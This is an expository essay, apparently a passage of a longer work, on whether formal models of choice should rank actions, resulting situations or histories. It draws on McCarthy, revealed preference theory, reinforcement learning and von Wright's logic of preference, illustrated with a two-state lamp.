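# Preferences over actions and preferences over resulting situations in formal models of agent choice

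## What a preference can rank: actions, situations and histories

A formal model of choice describes an agent, the options open to it, and an ordering, called its preference, that determines which option it takes. The agent can be a person, a firm, an animal or a computer program. A preference ranks one item above another or level with it, and the items can be of different kinds. Someone who would rather walk than drive is comparing actions, while someone who would rather live by the sea than in the city is comparing situations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025) lists situations, objects and actions among the things that preferences compare, and the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright had already distinguished preferences between states of affairs from preferences between means or methods in 1963.

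Anyone building a formal model has to specify whether a preference ranks actions, situations or histories, because a preference in a model is defined over a particular set of items. In conversation, people can leave this unstated.

In *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (2002) compared two of the options while seeking a logical description of the simplest agent that considers what it could do before acting. In one version, the agent has two actions available, works out the situation each would produce, and does the action whose resulting situation it prefers. In the other, it compares the actions themselves, given its current situation, and does the one it prefers. McCarthy illustrated the first version with a man he called greedy John, who can choose an action that leaves him with two million dollars or another that leaves him with one million. John's preference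 is only about situations. He prefers any situation in which he is richer, so he does the action that leaves him with two million.

### A lamp with one button

A situation is a complete description of everything the model represents about how things stand at one moment. McCarthy stressed that the situations an agent reasons about are approximations, not full states of the world, and he considered deciding what kind of thing they should be part of the problem of building human-level AI. An action is something the agent can do in a situation. A transition system lists situations and actions and specifies, for each situation and each action, the situation or situations to which the action can lead. The resulting situation is the one that holds after the agent does a given action in a given situation.

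In a simple example, a lamp has two situations, on and off. The agent can "press", which switches the lamp to the other situation, or "wait", which leaves it as it is. That gives four transitions.

| Situation | Action | Resulting situation |
|---|---|---|
| off | press | on |
| off | wait | off |
| on | press | off |
| on | wait | on |

The names of the actions don't indicate their results. "Press" names a finger movement, which switches the lamp on or off depending on its current state. If the actions were called "light the lamp" and "put out the lamp", comparing them would already mean comparing results. Waiting is also an action, since an agent that leaves the button alone has made a choice.

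The table gives the result of pressing even for an agent that never presses, and it does not determine which action the agent will take. Under McCarthy's rule, adding the agent's preferences to the list of possibilities determines a single course of events.

A history is the whole sequence of situations an agent passes through and actions it takes. If the lamp starts off, the agent might press and then wait (off, press, on, wait, on) or wait and then press (off, wait, off, press, on). Both histories end with the lamp on, but they differ in the order of the actions and in how long the lamp stayed off. The final situation, "on", doesn't record these differences. Even in this small example, the number of histories grows quickly. From a given start, two steps allow four histories and ten steps allow 1,024.

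### Rankings and the numbers attached to them

Logicians usually start from weak preference, written A ≽ B and read "A is at least as good as B". Strict preference, A ≻ B, holds when A is at least as good as B but B is not at least as good as A. Indifference, A ~ B, holds when each is at least as good as the other.

Most applications then add two conditions, completeness and transitivity, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) sets out along with doubts about them. Completeness requires that for any two items, one is at least as good as the other. Many people can't always make such comparisons. The encyclopedia's example is someone who has no idea whether the loss of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. Transitivity requires that if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.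 A coffee drinker who cannot taste one extra grain of sugar may violate this condition by being indifferent between each cup and the next in a row of a thousand, but strongly preferring the unsweetened cup at one end to the sweetest at the other. Neither problem arises in the lamp example, and "ranking" will mean a preference that is complete and transitive, with ties allowed.

A utility function assigns a number to each item so that a strictly preferred item gets a higher number and tied items get the same one. For a finite list, each item's utility can be the number of items it is at least as good as, counting itself. An agent that prefers the lamp on to off then has utility 2 for on and 1 for off. The numbers 100 and −3 would work equally well, because only their order is meaningful. The size of the gap becomes meaningful when the agent also ranks gambles, for instance a coin toss between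 two results against a third result for certain, but the lamp example involves no gambles.

### Different preferences about the same lamp

An agent that always prefers pressing to waiting has a fixed action preference, meaning that it ranks the actions the same way in every situation (press ≻ wait). If it acts on this preference, it will keep pressing, and the lamp will turn on and off repeatedly. There need not be anything wrong with such an agent, since it may like the click that pressing makes.

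A second agent presses when the lamp is off and waits when the lamp is on. It has an indexed action preference, which is a separate ranking of actions for each situation, because no single ranking of the two actions describes what it does. With the situation written as a subscript, its preferences are press ≻<sub>off</sub> wait and wait ≻<sub>on</sub> press. If the lamp starts off, this agent presses once and then always waits.

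The second agent's preference is the whole table, with one row for each situation. The table stays the same from one moment to the next, and the agent would change its mind only if the table changed. Two actions allow three rankings (one above the other, the reverse, or a tie), so two situations allow nine tables. The rows agree in three of the nine, and those three are the fixed preferences. A fixed preference is therefore a special case of an indexed one, and the share of tables whose rows all agree shrinks fast as the number of situations grows.

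McCarthy's formula for preferring actions is indexed, since it includes the situation alongside the two actions. Preferences are also indexed in preference-based reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns from comparisons ("this one is better than that one") instead of numerical rewards. *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs* (2025) studies a learner that picks a pair of actions in each state it visits and observes which one wins. In the paper's example of a recommendation page, the state is the user's current context, the user chooses between two displayed items, and the pair displayed can affect the next context. The paper also lets the comparisons vary over time, so in its model the table itself may change.

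A third agent prefers the lamp on to the lamp off. This is a situation preference because it ranks situations (on ≻ off). It doesn't refer to pressing or waiting, so someone who knew nothing about the button could hold it. For the same reason, it yields no behaviour by itself. To choose whether to press the button, the agent also needs the transitions and a rule for using them, such as "do whatever leads to the better situation".

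*Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray, 2024) lists preferences over actions, states and trajectories among the kinds of feedback that human experts can give a learning program, and compares how demanding they are for the expert. An expert who judges which of two actions is better in a given state, with the long run in view, has to know how things will turn out. Ranking states is less demanding because the expert doesn't have to compare actions. Preferences between trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions (called histories here), are the most common in practice. Experts find whole trajectories easy to judge because they can see what happened, but the program then has to work out which of the many steps made one trajectory better than another.

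In the lamp example, a preference between histories can distinguish histories that end in the same situation. An agent that wants light early prefers (off, press, on, wait, on) to (off, wait, off, press, on), though the lamp ends up on in both. *A General Framework for Expressing Preferences* offers a formal language for such comparisons, in which a formula gives the condition under which one history, A, is at least as good as another, B. For this agent, the condition could be that the lamp is on after A's first step or off after B's first step.

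### Translating a preference and explaining it

The agent that presses in the dark and waits in the light can be described in two ways. One description is its indexed action preference. The other is "on ≻ off", with the added rule that the agent does whatever leads to the better situation. The two descriptions agree in both situations. From off, pressing leads to on and waiting leads to off, so pressing is better. From on, pressing leads to off and waiting leads to on, so waiting is better. Anyone who has the table of transitions can derive either description from the other.

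McCarthy wrote the general form of this link as an equivalence: the agent prefers action a₁ to action a₂ in situation s exactly when it prefers the result of a₁ in s to the result of a₂ in s. The question of translation is whether a given preference over actions has a counterpart over situations that satisfies such an equivalence, or vice versa. Once the transitions and the form of the link are fixed, this question is purely mathematical, and one can answer it by calculation without looking inside the agent.

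The equivalence leaves open which of the two preferences explains the other. The agent may want the light on and favour pressing in the dark for that reason. Or it may simply tend to press in the dark and leave a lit lamp alone, in which case "it prefers on to off" is an observer's shorthand for that tendency. The equivalence is true in both cases, but it lacks the direction that an explanation has. Similarly, given the angle of the sun, we can work out a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow or the length from the height, but only the height explains the length.

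McCarthy compared two tic-tac-toe programs that would make the same moves. The usual program examines the available moves and where they lead. But the game has so few positions that a programmer could instead store the right move for each in a table, and the program would look up its move without examining any alternatives. He pointed out that Ken Thompson had built chess programs of this second kind for endgames with five or fewer pieces. McCarthy concluded that whether a system chooses by comparing consequences depends on its structure and not just on its behaviour. A person can move from the first structure to the second, since practice, as he noted, often replaces deliberate choice with an immediate response.

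The same two designs are possible for the lamp. One device stores two rules, "if off, press" and "if on, wait". The other stores "on is better than off" together with the four transitions, and computes its action from these at each step. The two behave identically with this lamp, so no record of their past behaviour with it can distinguish them, but a change to the lamp might. Suppose an electrician rewires it so that it switches between on and off at every step unless the agent presses the button. Once the lamp is off, the first device presses at every step and so keeps it off. The second device, if it receives the new transitions, waits for the lamp to turn on and then keeps pressing to hold it on. Without the new transitions, it would also keep the lamp off.

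McCarthy proposed a similar experiment on apes. An ape moves a lever, a prize falls, and a row of six baffles, each set one of two ways, deflects it towards the ape or a rival. There are 64 possible settings. If an ape trained on 32 of them handles the other 32 without further trial and error, McCarthy thought it reasonable to conclude that the ape can predict where the prize will bounce. That seems fair, though an ape that had found a shortcut covering all 64 settings would also pass. McCarthy conceded that with a single baffle the ape might simply learn a rule, and that an observer might be unable to tell whether it had.

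The formula a₁ ≻<sub>s</sub> a₂ does not show whether the preference between the actions comes from what follows them. In the method Abdelkareem and colleagues describe, it does. The method simulates taking each action in state s and then following the program's current policy, and it compares the expected returns. An expert who marks one of two actions as better might supply the same formula, with or without considering what comes next.

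According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists before the twentieth century largely agreed that people pursue pleasure. By this account, a person preferred X to Y because X gave more utility, meaning more pleasure. Vilfredo Pareto argued in 1909 that nobody had an accurate way to measure such quantities and that social scientists should keep to comparisons of more and less. Later theorists took preference as basic and constructed utility numbers to reflect it. It remained true that a person prefers X to Y exactly when X has the higher utility, but "utility" no longer meant pleasure, and X now had the higher utility because the person preferred it.

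*Language-based Decisions* (2021) discusses models in the tradition of the statistician Leonard Savage, in which "act" has its own technical meaning. In these models, agents ultimately care about outcomes and actions are the means to them, but the paper describes preferences regarding actions as arguably the models' closest point of contact with observable choice. It then discusses a model by Blume, Easley and Halpern that takes acts and a language as primary and constructs the states and outcomes from them. Someone could accept that construction as a sound way to get from evidence to theory and still hold that the agent cares about outcomes first.

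Whether preferences over actions can be translated into a ranking of situations is a separate question from whether such a ranking explains an agent's choices, but the answer to the first can constrain the second. If no ranking of situations, combined with the transitions and the rule "do whatever leads to the better situation", yields the agent's choices, then the agent cannot be making them by applying that rule to such a ranking. If some ranking does yield them, either preferences over actions or preferences over situations could still explain the choices, and deciding between the two takes other evidence, about how the agent works or what reasons it has.

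## The case for ranking actions directly

People who build models of choice from a ranking of actions have given quite different reasons for doing so, to do with evidence, description, morality and computing time. By contrast, Poole and Mackworth (2023), in *Agent Design Space*, part of their textbook on artificial intelligence, hold that the only reason to choose one action over another is that it leads to more desirable outcomes. They add that a teacher who does not know what her actions would do has no reason to prefer any of them. If they are right, a ranking of actions always derives from a ranking of outcomes, and models should not start from actions.

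### What an observer can see

The argument from evidence has two premises and a conclusion.

1. An agent only ever chooses between actions. Greedy John cannot choose to have two million dollars. He can only do something that he expects to leave him with two million dollars.
2. An observer's evidence about what an agent prefers comes from what the agent chooses.
3. So the evidence bears first on a ranking of actions, and any ranking of situations is a further inference.

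The best-known version of the argument is Paul Samuelson's revealed preference theory. In 1938 the economist proposed to "start anew" and define preferences by choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that this would remove mental states from the definition. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, traces the motive to a widespread belief, which Pareto had shared, that nobody could measure utility. Economists usually apply the theory to bundles of goods, not to actions as such, but buying something is an action, and the argument also applies to other actions, such as pressing a button.

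Suppose someone takes the apple when offered an apple or a pear, the pear when offered a pear or a plum, and the apple when offered an apple or a plum. Assigning utilities of 3 to the apple, 2 to the pear and 1 to the plum reproduces all three choices and predicts that she will take the apple if offered all three fruits. If she had taken the plum over the apple, no assignment of numbers would fit her choices. Beck credits Sydney Afriat (1967) with showing how to construct a utility function from a finite set of observed choices, and economists now use such functions to predict choices they have not observed.

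Defining preference by choice also removes a problem with completeness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, completeness becomes automatic if the agent has to choose something. The person who can't compare the pyramids with the panda will still choose one when forced. A single choice doesn't distinguish preference from indifference, but making the chosen option slightly worse can. In Thoma's (2021) *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, a flatmate knows that Thoma isn't indifferent between coffee and tea because she would stick to her choice even if he had misplaced the drink and made it slightly harder to get.

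The standard objection is that a choice shows what an agent wants only given what it believes. Decancq, in *Taking Preferences Seriously*, quotes an example from a 2012 book by the philosopher Daniel Hausman. Romeo finds Juliet in the tomb and takes poison because he thinks she is dead. She has taken a potion that simulates death, so his real options are to die or to elope with her. If choice defined preference, Romeo would prefer death to eloping with Juliet, but he doesn't. He is wrong about his options. Such mistakes can also lead observers to make wrong predictions. Beck discusses Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi in the belief that it is avocado cream. Anyone who concludes that Sam likes wasabi will probably be wrong about what he would want to eat at the next dinner.

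Romeo's choice does show that he ranked drinking the poison above not drinking it. The mistake is to infer that he ranked one situation, death, above another, life with Juliet. Kuran (1990), in *Private and Public Preferences*, distinguishes the two kinds of ranking with the example of a man who joins a riot against the government. It is a truism that he would rather riot than not, but he need not want a change of government, since he may simply think it dangerous not to join in.

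Someone who wants to rank only actions can accept the objection so far, but must still say what the ranking is indexed to. Juliet is alive, though Romeo believes she is dead. If someone had told him about the potion, her condition would have been exactly the same, but he would have ranked the same two actions the other way round. The index therefore has to include his beliefs, which are mental states of the kind Samuelson wanted to do without.

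Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts this but argues that the revealed preference theorist gives up little by doing so. The modeller describes the options to fit the agent's beliefs and still treats preference itself as choice. Romeo believed Juliet was dead, so on this description he chose death over living without her, which sounds right.

Hausman (2023), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, replies that on Thoma's proposal an observer can no longer see what the agent chose. He borrows a case from Francesco Guala in which Vincent eats at Pizza Bella Napoli because he prefers it to Pizza Vesuvio, while Tony eats there because he wrongly believes that Pizza Vesuvio is closed. On Thoma's proposal, the two made different choices, though they did the same thing. To find out what Tony believes, we also have to assume something about what he wants. Hausman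 points out that even taking someone's word for a belief assumes that the speaker aims to tell the truth.

Schwarz, in *Objects of revealed preference*, finds both positions too coarse because belief comes in degrees. Someone who merely suspects that an apple is wax might still take it, depending on how strong the suspicion is and how bad it would be to end up with a wax apple. A modeller can represent the choice as a gamble with two results, but then the description of what the agent ranks includes results again.

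Hausman also objects that if preferring something just means choosing it, "he preferred it" is a correct but useless answer to every question about why David chose as he did. *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences* (Vredenburgh 2020) defends a different kind of explanation, in which a preference shows how one choice fits with many others rather than naming a cause. Thoma quotes an early version of this idea from the economist Ian Little (1949), who compared a preference ranking to a map of England. The map comes entirely from the terrain, but Little thought it still explained the terrain.

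Ranking actions directly seems reasonable for familiar choices, but it doesn't help much with new ones. In Hausman's voting example, someone's past votes between candidates P and Q help predict a vote between R and S only to the extent that they are evidence of which policies and personalities the voter likes. And no single voter chooses who wins. Games raise the same problem, since a player needs preferences between results when the opponent will determine which one occurs. *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory* (Hausman 2000) uses games as its main illustration in arguing for abandoning the notion of revealed preference altogether.

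Most philosophers side with Hausman in treating preferences as judgements that explain choices. Thoma's best argument for the minority view, which identifies preference with consistent choice, is that it is more general. People choose from habit, impulse, obligation or long deliberation, and researchers have also applied decision theory to rats and pigeons. The minority view covers all of these without a separate psychology for each. Beck answers that defining a mental state by its causal role, whatever mechanism plays that role, gives the same generality. If so, generality gives no special support to ranking actions. That leaves only the modest premise that observers get their evidence from actions, even when they are trying to learn about something else.

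### Ranking without a list of results

A second argument is that to rank the situations its actions might produce, an agent first needs descriptions of those situations. Nobody has a full set of such descriptions for ordinary choices. People still rank ordinary actions, so their rankings can't depend on having a full set.

Hausman gives an example that helps this argument, although he draws a different conclusion from it. Whether Jack prefers two scoops of ice cream to one depends on whether he has just eaten a large dinner, whether he is on a diet and whether the second scoop is likely to drip on his suit. Hausman concludes that Jack has no preference between one scoop and two as such. In the economist's idealised model, Jack ranks complete states of the world that differ only in the number of scoops. Hausman concedes that such a complete ranking would be a remarkable intellectual achievement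 and that real people don't have one.

Ranking actions directly can take far fewer comparisons than ranking the resulting situations. In Thoma's example, she has coffee one morning because she likes the taste, and tea the next because she wants to stay calm for an important meeting. To rank the results consistently, a modeller may have to record whether she has a meeting, how nice the coffee is, whether the milk is running low, whether she is pressed for time and whether she is trying to impress a tea drinker. If each of these five circumstances is a yes-or-no matter, there are 32 combinations. With two drinks, that makes 64 situations and 2,016 pairs to compare. Ranking the two actions in each combination of circumstances takes 32 comparisons, and on any given morning Thoma needs only one.

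The first premise is the weak one, because a ranking of situations need not be a list. An agent can instead rank situations by their features. Greedy John's rule that richer is better covers every situation he will ever be in, including ones nobody has described. Poole and Mackworth give more realistic cases. Typical computer buyers have no idea what hardware to buy but know what they want the machine to do, and a traveller may want to take part in a local custom without knowing what the local customs are.

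A defender of action rankings can reply that such a rule is only as good as the features it uses. John's rule ignores everything except money, and a rule for Jack would have to weigh his suit against his diet. This is true, but it supports only the weaker claim that ranking two actions may be easier than finding the right features. Ranking actions still isn't the only way to avoid a list.

A ranking of actions must also specify the circumstances in which each action is taken. If a modeller records only "drink coffee" and "drink tea", Thoma's two mornings yield a strict preference in each direction, which is a contradiction. Schwarz similarly points out that an agent's preferences between actions described in terms such as "taking the thing on the left" will shift from one choice to the next even when its values stay the same. Indexing actions to circumstances removes the contradiction. The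 index contains only circumstances that hold before the action, so the modeller still doesn't have to list results.

But Thoma's own reason for including the meeting in the index, and not the colour of the kettle, is a result she expects, namely that tea will leave her less nervous. A program could learn by trial and error that the meeting affects her choice and the kettle's colour doesn't, without any information about why. So an observer can compile the ranking without considering results, even if Thoma herself could not have formed it that way. The model by Blume, Easley and Halpern goes further, since it doesn't take even the states and outcomes as given.

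### Preferences about the doing itself

Suppose Ann promised her uncle before he died that she would visit his grave every spring. She expects an afternoon at the cemetery to leave her and everyone else as well off as an afternoon at home, but she still prefers to go because she promised. Apart from the promise, she rates the two resulting situations equally, so her preference between the actions must come from something besides those ratings.

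An economist can't dismiss Ann's concern for her promise as something other than a preference. Hausman argues that if preferences are to determine choices, they must include everything the agent considers relevant, including moral commitments. A ranking that left out Ann's promise would give the wrong prediction every spring. But Hausman also takes preferences to rank states of the world, so he could accept that promises count and still deny that agents rank actions directly. He could add "Ann has broken her promise" to the description of the resulting situation, though this has problems of its own.

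A more psychological objection is that people who seem averse to an action are really averse to what they imagine it will cause. *Simulating Murder* (Cushman et al., 2012) tested this by having participants carry out pretend violence they knew was harmless, such as firing a fake gun at an experimenter's face. The researchers measured peripheral vasoconstriction, a narrowing of blood vessels that they treated as a sign of aversion. It increased more when people performed the pretend violence than when they watched it or made harmless movements of similar physical effort. If the reaction came only from picturing a victim, watching should have produced about as much vasoconstriction.

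The experiment is some evidence that people are averse to the action itself, but it doesn't show that they rank actions, because someone's blood vessels may narrow before an action they would choose anyway. The paper does link these reactions to moral judgement, since people who reacted more strongly were less willing to endorse harming someone in a moral dilemma. The participants may also have reacted from habit, having learned to associate guns with real injuries. In that case the aversion originally came from the results of actions, but it now occurs even when the person knows that no injury will follow.

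Poole and Mackworth allow an agent to have a maintenance goal, which is a proposition that must be true in every state it visits. Their example is a robot that is not to make a mess or hurt anyone. If the proposition is "nobody is hurt", the goal treats the robot's hitting someone and a stranger's hitting someone as the same failure, but many people who refuse to do harm care a great deal about the difference. A robot could track it if the description of each state recorded who had done what, but that again means writing the action into the situation.

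### Stored rankings and the cost of prediction

The last argument comes from engineering. An agent has to act while its action is still useful, but predicting an action's results takes time, and predicting further ahead takes longer. Looking up a stored ranking of actions takes hardly any time, so an agent with limited time can do better by consulting one than by predicting each action's results.

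Poole and Mackworth provide most of the support for ranking actions directly. Their delivery robot can't think for long about the best way around a person in a corridor. In another example, an agent's plan improves the longer it computes, but every moment of delay reduces the plan's value. The agent does best to stop after about 2.5 units of time, and after 4.3 units it would have done better to act on its first guess. One remedy they describe is to reason in advance and store an action for each state in a table, as in McCarthy's second tic-tac-toe program.

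An agent can also learn such a table from experience. For each situation and action, it stores a number that estimates how well that action turns out, which researchers call an action value. After each attempt it moves the number part of the way towards what actually happened:

new value = old value + α × (result − old value)

Here α is a fraction that sets how fast the agent learns. In reinforcement learning, this design is called model-free. A model-based agent computes its action values when it needs them by looking ahead, as the lamp device that stored the transitions did.

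The two designs behave differently when circumstances change, as the lamp devices did after the rewiring, but an agent that learns can eventually correct a stored ranking. Suppose a robot collects parcels and has to choose between two corridors. The left one has always led to ten parcels and the right one to four, so the robot's stored values are 10 and 4. One night the staff clear out the room on the left. A model-based robot that is told this computes 0 for left and 4 for right, and goes right on its next trip. A model-free robot can't use this information, because it stores only the two values. With α at one half, it goes left twice and finds nothing, which lowers the value of left to 5 and then to 2.5, and it goes right on the third trip. With α at one tenth, it would make nine wasted trips before going right.

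The model-free robot can also miss improvements entirely. If the staff leave the left room alone and put twenty parcels in the right one, the robot keeps collecting its ten from the left, because only a visit to the right can change the value for going right. Designers therefore often make such agents try lower-ranked actions now and then. When a result comes at the end of several actions, the simplest learning rules are also slow to update the values of the earlier actions. The first trip changes the value of the last action, the second trip changes the value of the one before it, and so on.

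Storing a ranking can also take a lot of memory. Poole and Mackworth calculate that thirty yes-or-no propositions distinguish 1,073,741,824 states, and a full table would need a row for each. A black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels has 2<sup>784</sup> possible states, so programs that recognise handwritten digits work from features such as line segments. A ranking over features is much smaller, but it gives the same ranking for two situations that differ only in something the features leave out. In practice, designers mix the two approaches. Poole and Mackworth's robot, for example, can plan its day in advance and then replan when someone wants coffee early.

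They could object that this is consistent with their claim. The numbers 10 and 4 are parcel counts, so the stored ranking summarizes past results, and the robot goes left because going left has led to better outcomes. That correctly explains where the numbers came from. But on the two trips after the staff clear the room, there is nothing on the left to collect. The stored ranking still sends the robot left, while a ranking of the results actually available would send it the other way.

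Whether those trips refute Poole and Mackworth depends on what they mean by a reason. If a reason is whatever makes the agent act, their claim is false of the model-free robot. The robot is not a counterexample if they mean whatever justifies an action, since a designer would choose stored values for their results, which are usually better for the computing time. The argument from evidence doesn't count against the claim on this second reading either, because it concerns what observers can find out. Ann is a harder case, since she thinks her promise justifies the visit and doesn't expect the visit to make anything better.

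In the first edition of *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, Poole and Mackworth wrote that agents act to have better outcomes "for themselves". Later editions say that agents "normally" act to have better outcomes and drop "for themselves", but they keep the sentence about the only reason. On a page titled *Agents*, the first edition also made it true by definition that an agent without preferences doesn't care which state of the world it ends up in, and inferred that it doesn't matter what such an agent does. On that definition, Ann's indifference between the two afternoons would leave her no basis for choosing. But that conclusion follows from how Poole and Mackworth use the word "preference", and Ann will still go to the cemetery.

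## Whether everyday preferences between actions can be stated without situations

Ann's preference is easy to put into words: she would rather go to the cemetery than stay at home. The sentence names two actions and mentions no situation. But Ann wouldn't go if her daughter had a high fever that day, or if a flood had closed the only road. A general account of what she prefers would have to cover such cases, which raises the worry that a ranking of actions can't state everyday preferences at all. As an argument, it runs:

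1. What people would rather do depends on their circumstances and on what their actions would bring about.
2. A ranking of action names, such as "press above wait", records neither.
3. So a ranking of action names can't express what people would rather do.

A preference between actions on a single occasion can be stated without mentioning the situation, even if it depends on the situation. Someone beside a dark lamp who says "I'd rather press than wait" has stated her preference, even if she would say the opposite beside a lit one. She would need to mention the lamp's state only if her statement had to hold on other occasions too. So the argument that preferences between actions must mention situations applies to standing preferences, which hold from one situation to the next.

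### A lamp and a load of bricks

None of the three fixed rankings of pressing the switch and waiting matches the standing preference "I want the light on." An agent that always prefers pressing also turns the lamp off when it is already on, and an agent that always prefers waiting never turns it on. If the two actions are tied, the agent may choose either one at any time, so it may leave the lamp off indefinitely.

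The first premise has exceptions, such as the agent that always presses because it likes the click. Similarly, people who would rather walk than drive often just enjoy walking, but most of them would still drive an injured friend to hospital, so even preferences like theirs usually depend on circumstances. The premise seems true of nearly all everyday preferences, which is enough to make the worry serious.

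The relevant circumstance can be a fact about the agent's plans as well as a fact about an object, such as the lamp. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whether someone prefers a batch of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether she means to keep warm, build a shelter or make a sculpture. Two customers in the same builder's yard, with the same goods in front of them, could therefore rank "take the wood" and "take the bricks" in opposite ways.

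Economists have tried to account for how goods are used by combining preferences over goods with "household production functions", which describe what a household can make from the goods it has. Because these functions are very hard to determine, many people think it simpler to rank sentences that describe states of the world. Most philosophers also take preferences to compare propositions. If they are right, a complete statement of a preference between wood and bricks must include what the wood and bricks are for.

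### Von Wright's suspicion and Mulligan's reply

Von Wright distinguished preferences between states of affairs from preferences between means or methods, and came to suspect that states of affairs were the more basic objects of preference. A state of affairs is something that may or may not be the case, such as the lamp being on. It usually specifies much less than a situation does, since many different situations can include a lit lamp.

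In *Is preference primitive?*, Mulligan discusses a passage in which von Wright asks what it is to prefer one country to another. Von Wright suggests that it is to prefer visiting the first, living in it or trading with it, and more generally to prefer a state of affairs involving the first country to a corresponding one involving the second. He thinks the same of fruit. Someone who prefers apples to pears may prefer the taste, which is roughly to prefer a state in which the taste of apples is present to one in which the taste of pears is. He concludes that preferences between states of affairs seem more basic because we use them to explain preferences between things, but he does not claim that this is always so.

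Von Wright treats preferences between countries as preferences between actions, such as visiting them, and treats those in turn as preferences between states of affairs. Mulligan questions both moves. Against the first, he considers someone who would rather live in Sweden than in France and can explain why by saying "I prefer Sweden to France". If that is her reason, her preference for the country motivates her preference for living there, so they can't be the same preference. A sceptic could accept this and say that preferring Sweden still consists in other preferences about what to do there. Mulligan allows that she may have come to prefer Sweden through things she did in both countries, but he points out that her preference for the country can still motivate what she wants to do now. That seems right, but it is harder to see what her preference for Sweden would amount to if she had no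 preferences about what she did there or what happened there.

The move from actions to states of affairs matters more for the worry. Mulligan argues, by analogy with intention, that preferring to smoke rather than sing is not the same as preferring that one smokes rather than that one sings. If Sam intends to smoke, what he intends contains no explicit reference to Sam, but "Sam intends that he himself smokes" adds one. The addition isn't trivial. Suppose Sam has forgotten that he is employee 14, reads a work rota, and hopes that employee 14 will sing at the office party. He prefers that employee 14 sing, but he may not prefer to sing.

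Mulligan concedes that the analogy with intention has a limit, because there is a well-known argument that intending to do something is intending that something be so. When Sam intends to smoke tomorrow, "tomorrow" isn't when he has the intention, so it must be part of what he intends. Mulligan can't see how to make the same argument about preference, as long as preferring is not just choosing or deciding. But Sam can also prefer to smoke tomorrow rather than today, and "tomorrow" isn't when he has that preference either. If the argument works for intention, it seems to work for preference too. It may work for neither, because "smoke tomorrow" includes a time but still lacks a subject. *The Concept of a Genuine Preference*, a chapter on preference in formal decision theory, agrees with Mulligan that preferences, like intentions, can have objects that no sentence captures.

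The worry is only slightly stronger if Mulligan is wrong, because rewriting actions as propositions about actions doesn't add their results to the ranking. "That I press" is a state of affairs, but it describes the pressing, not the lamp afterwards. An agent that always ranks "that I press" above "that I wait" will still keep switching the lamp on and off.

Von Wright's distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic preferences is more useful here. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats, one drinker prefers claret to hock because she likes the taste more, and another because claret is better for her health. The first preference is intrinsic, while the second is extrinsic because the drinker has a further reason for it. Preferences between methods are usually extrinsic, since a method is a way of getting something else.

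Both drinkers can truthfully say "I prefer claret to hock". If a doctor announces that hock is the healthier wine, only the second drinker will switch. So an extrinsic preference can be stated without mentioning results, as long as the statement is meant to describe only what the drinker prefers today and not how that preference would change with news about results.

### Other things being equal

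People often qualify their general preferences. Seligman and Girard (2011), in *Flexibility in Ceteris Paribus Reasoning*, cite von Wright's example of someone who prefers her raincoat to her umbrella, everything else being equal. Logicians call this a *ceteris paribus* preference.

Von Wright explained such preferences by the changes a person would rather see, given what she has already. There are four cases.

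| What she has now | What she would rather see |
|---|---|
| both | the umbrella go than the raincoat go |
| only the raincoat | no change than a swap for the umbrella |
| only the umbrella | a swap for the raincoat than no change |
| neither | a raincoat arrive than an umbrella arrive |

The changes differ in each row, but all four rows compare ending up with only the raincoat and ending up with only the umbrella. One ranking of those two results therefore covers the whole table.

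The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone who already has a cat and says she prefers having a dog to having a cat may mean that she would rather have both than just the cat. In that case, we can't tell which results she is comparing from the words "dog" and "cat" alone. We also have to know what she has now.

For von Wright, preferring the raincoat to the umbrella, other things being equal, means preferring it in wind and in still air, and so on for every other fact the model describes. If the model describes ten other yes-or-no facts, the preference must hold in 1,024 comparisons. In *The logic of preference reconsidered* (1972), he called this kind of preference "holistic". It holds between two states when it holds between every pair of possible worlds that differ only in those two states. Someone who would take the umbrella on a hot day and the raincoat on any other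 day has no holistic preference between them. Holistic preferences therefore don't put all states into one order, and von Wright blamed much confusion in earlier work on the failure to notice this.

Holding everything else in a possible world equal is a demanding condition. In *What is ceteris paribus preference?*, Hansson derives preferences between states of affairs from preferences between alternatives that are complete only relative to a context. Such alternatives are closer to what people have in mind when they state a preference about raincoats.

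Applying the proviso to the lamp explains why the fixed rankings failed. The agent that wants light has no preference between pressing and waiting, other things being equal, because it prefers pressing when the lamp is off and waiting when it is on. We also can't compare the actions with their results held equal, because pressing and waiting never lead to the same situation from the same start. To find out whether an agent likes pressing for its own sake, an experimenter would have to disconnect the lamp and see whether the agent still pressed.

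Logicians also read the proviso as "other things being normal", which *Everything Else Being Equal* (van Benthem, Girard and Roy, 2008) distinguishes from "other things being equal". Suppose a man prefers red wine to white, but not if the red is poisoned and the white isn't. The poisoned glass is no exception to his preference on either reading. On the "equal" reading this is because the wines differ in more than colour, and on the "normal" reading it is because poisoned wine isn't normal. If both wines are poisoned, however, he must still prefer the red on the "equal" reading, while his preference doesn't apply on the "normal" one.

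On both readings, the proviso "other things being equal" refers to situations, either those to compare or those to leave out. Nobody could check whether "I'd rather take my raincoat than my umbrella, other things being equal" is true without considering the situations in which the speaker might take either one, even though it looks like a plain ranking of two actions.

### Actions named after their results

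The second premise is doubtful because ordinary names for actions, unlike "press", often include a result. Someone has opened a window only if it came open, and the same is true of paying off a loan or waking a baby. Some of these names also include a circumstance, since only a shut window can be opened and only a sleeping baby can be woken.

An action name that mentions one result, such as "open the window", still leaves out the rest of the resulting situation, including whether rain will come in or papers will blow off the desk. Someone who would rather open the window than leave it shut will usually change her mind in a storm.

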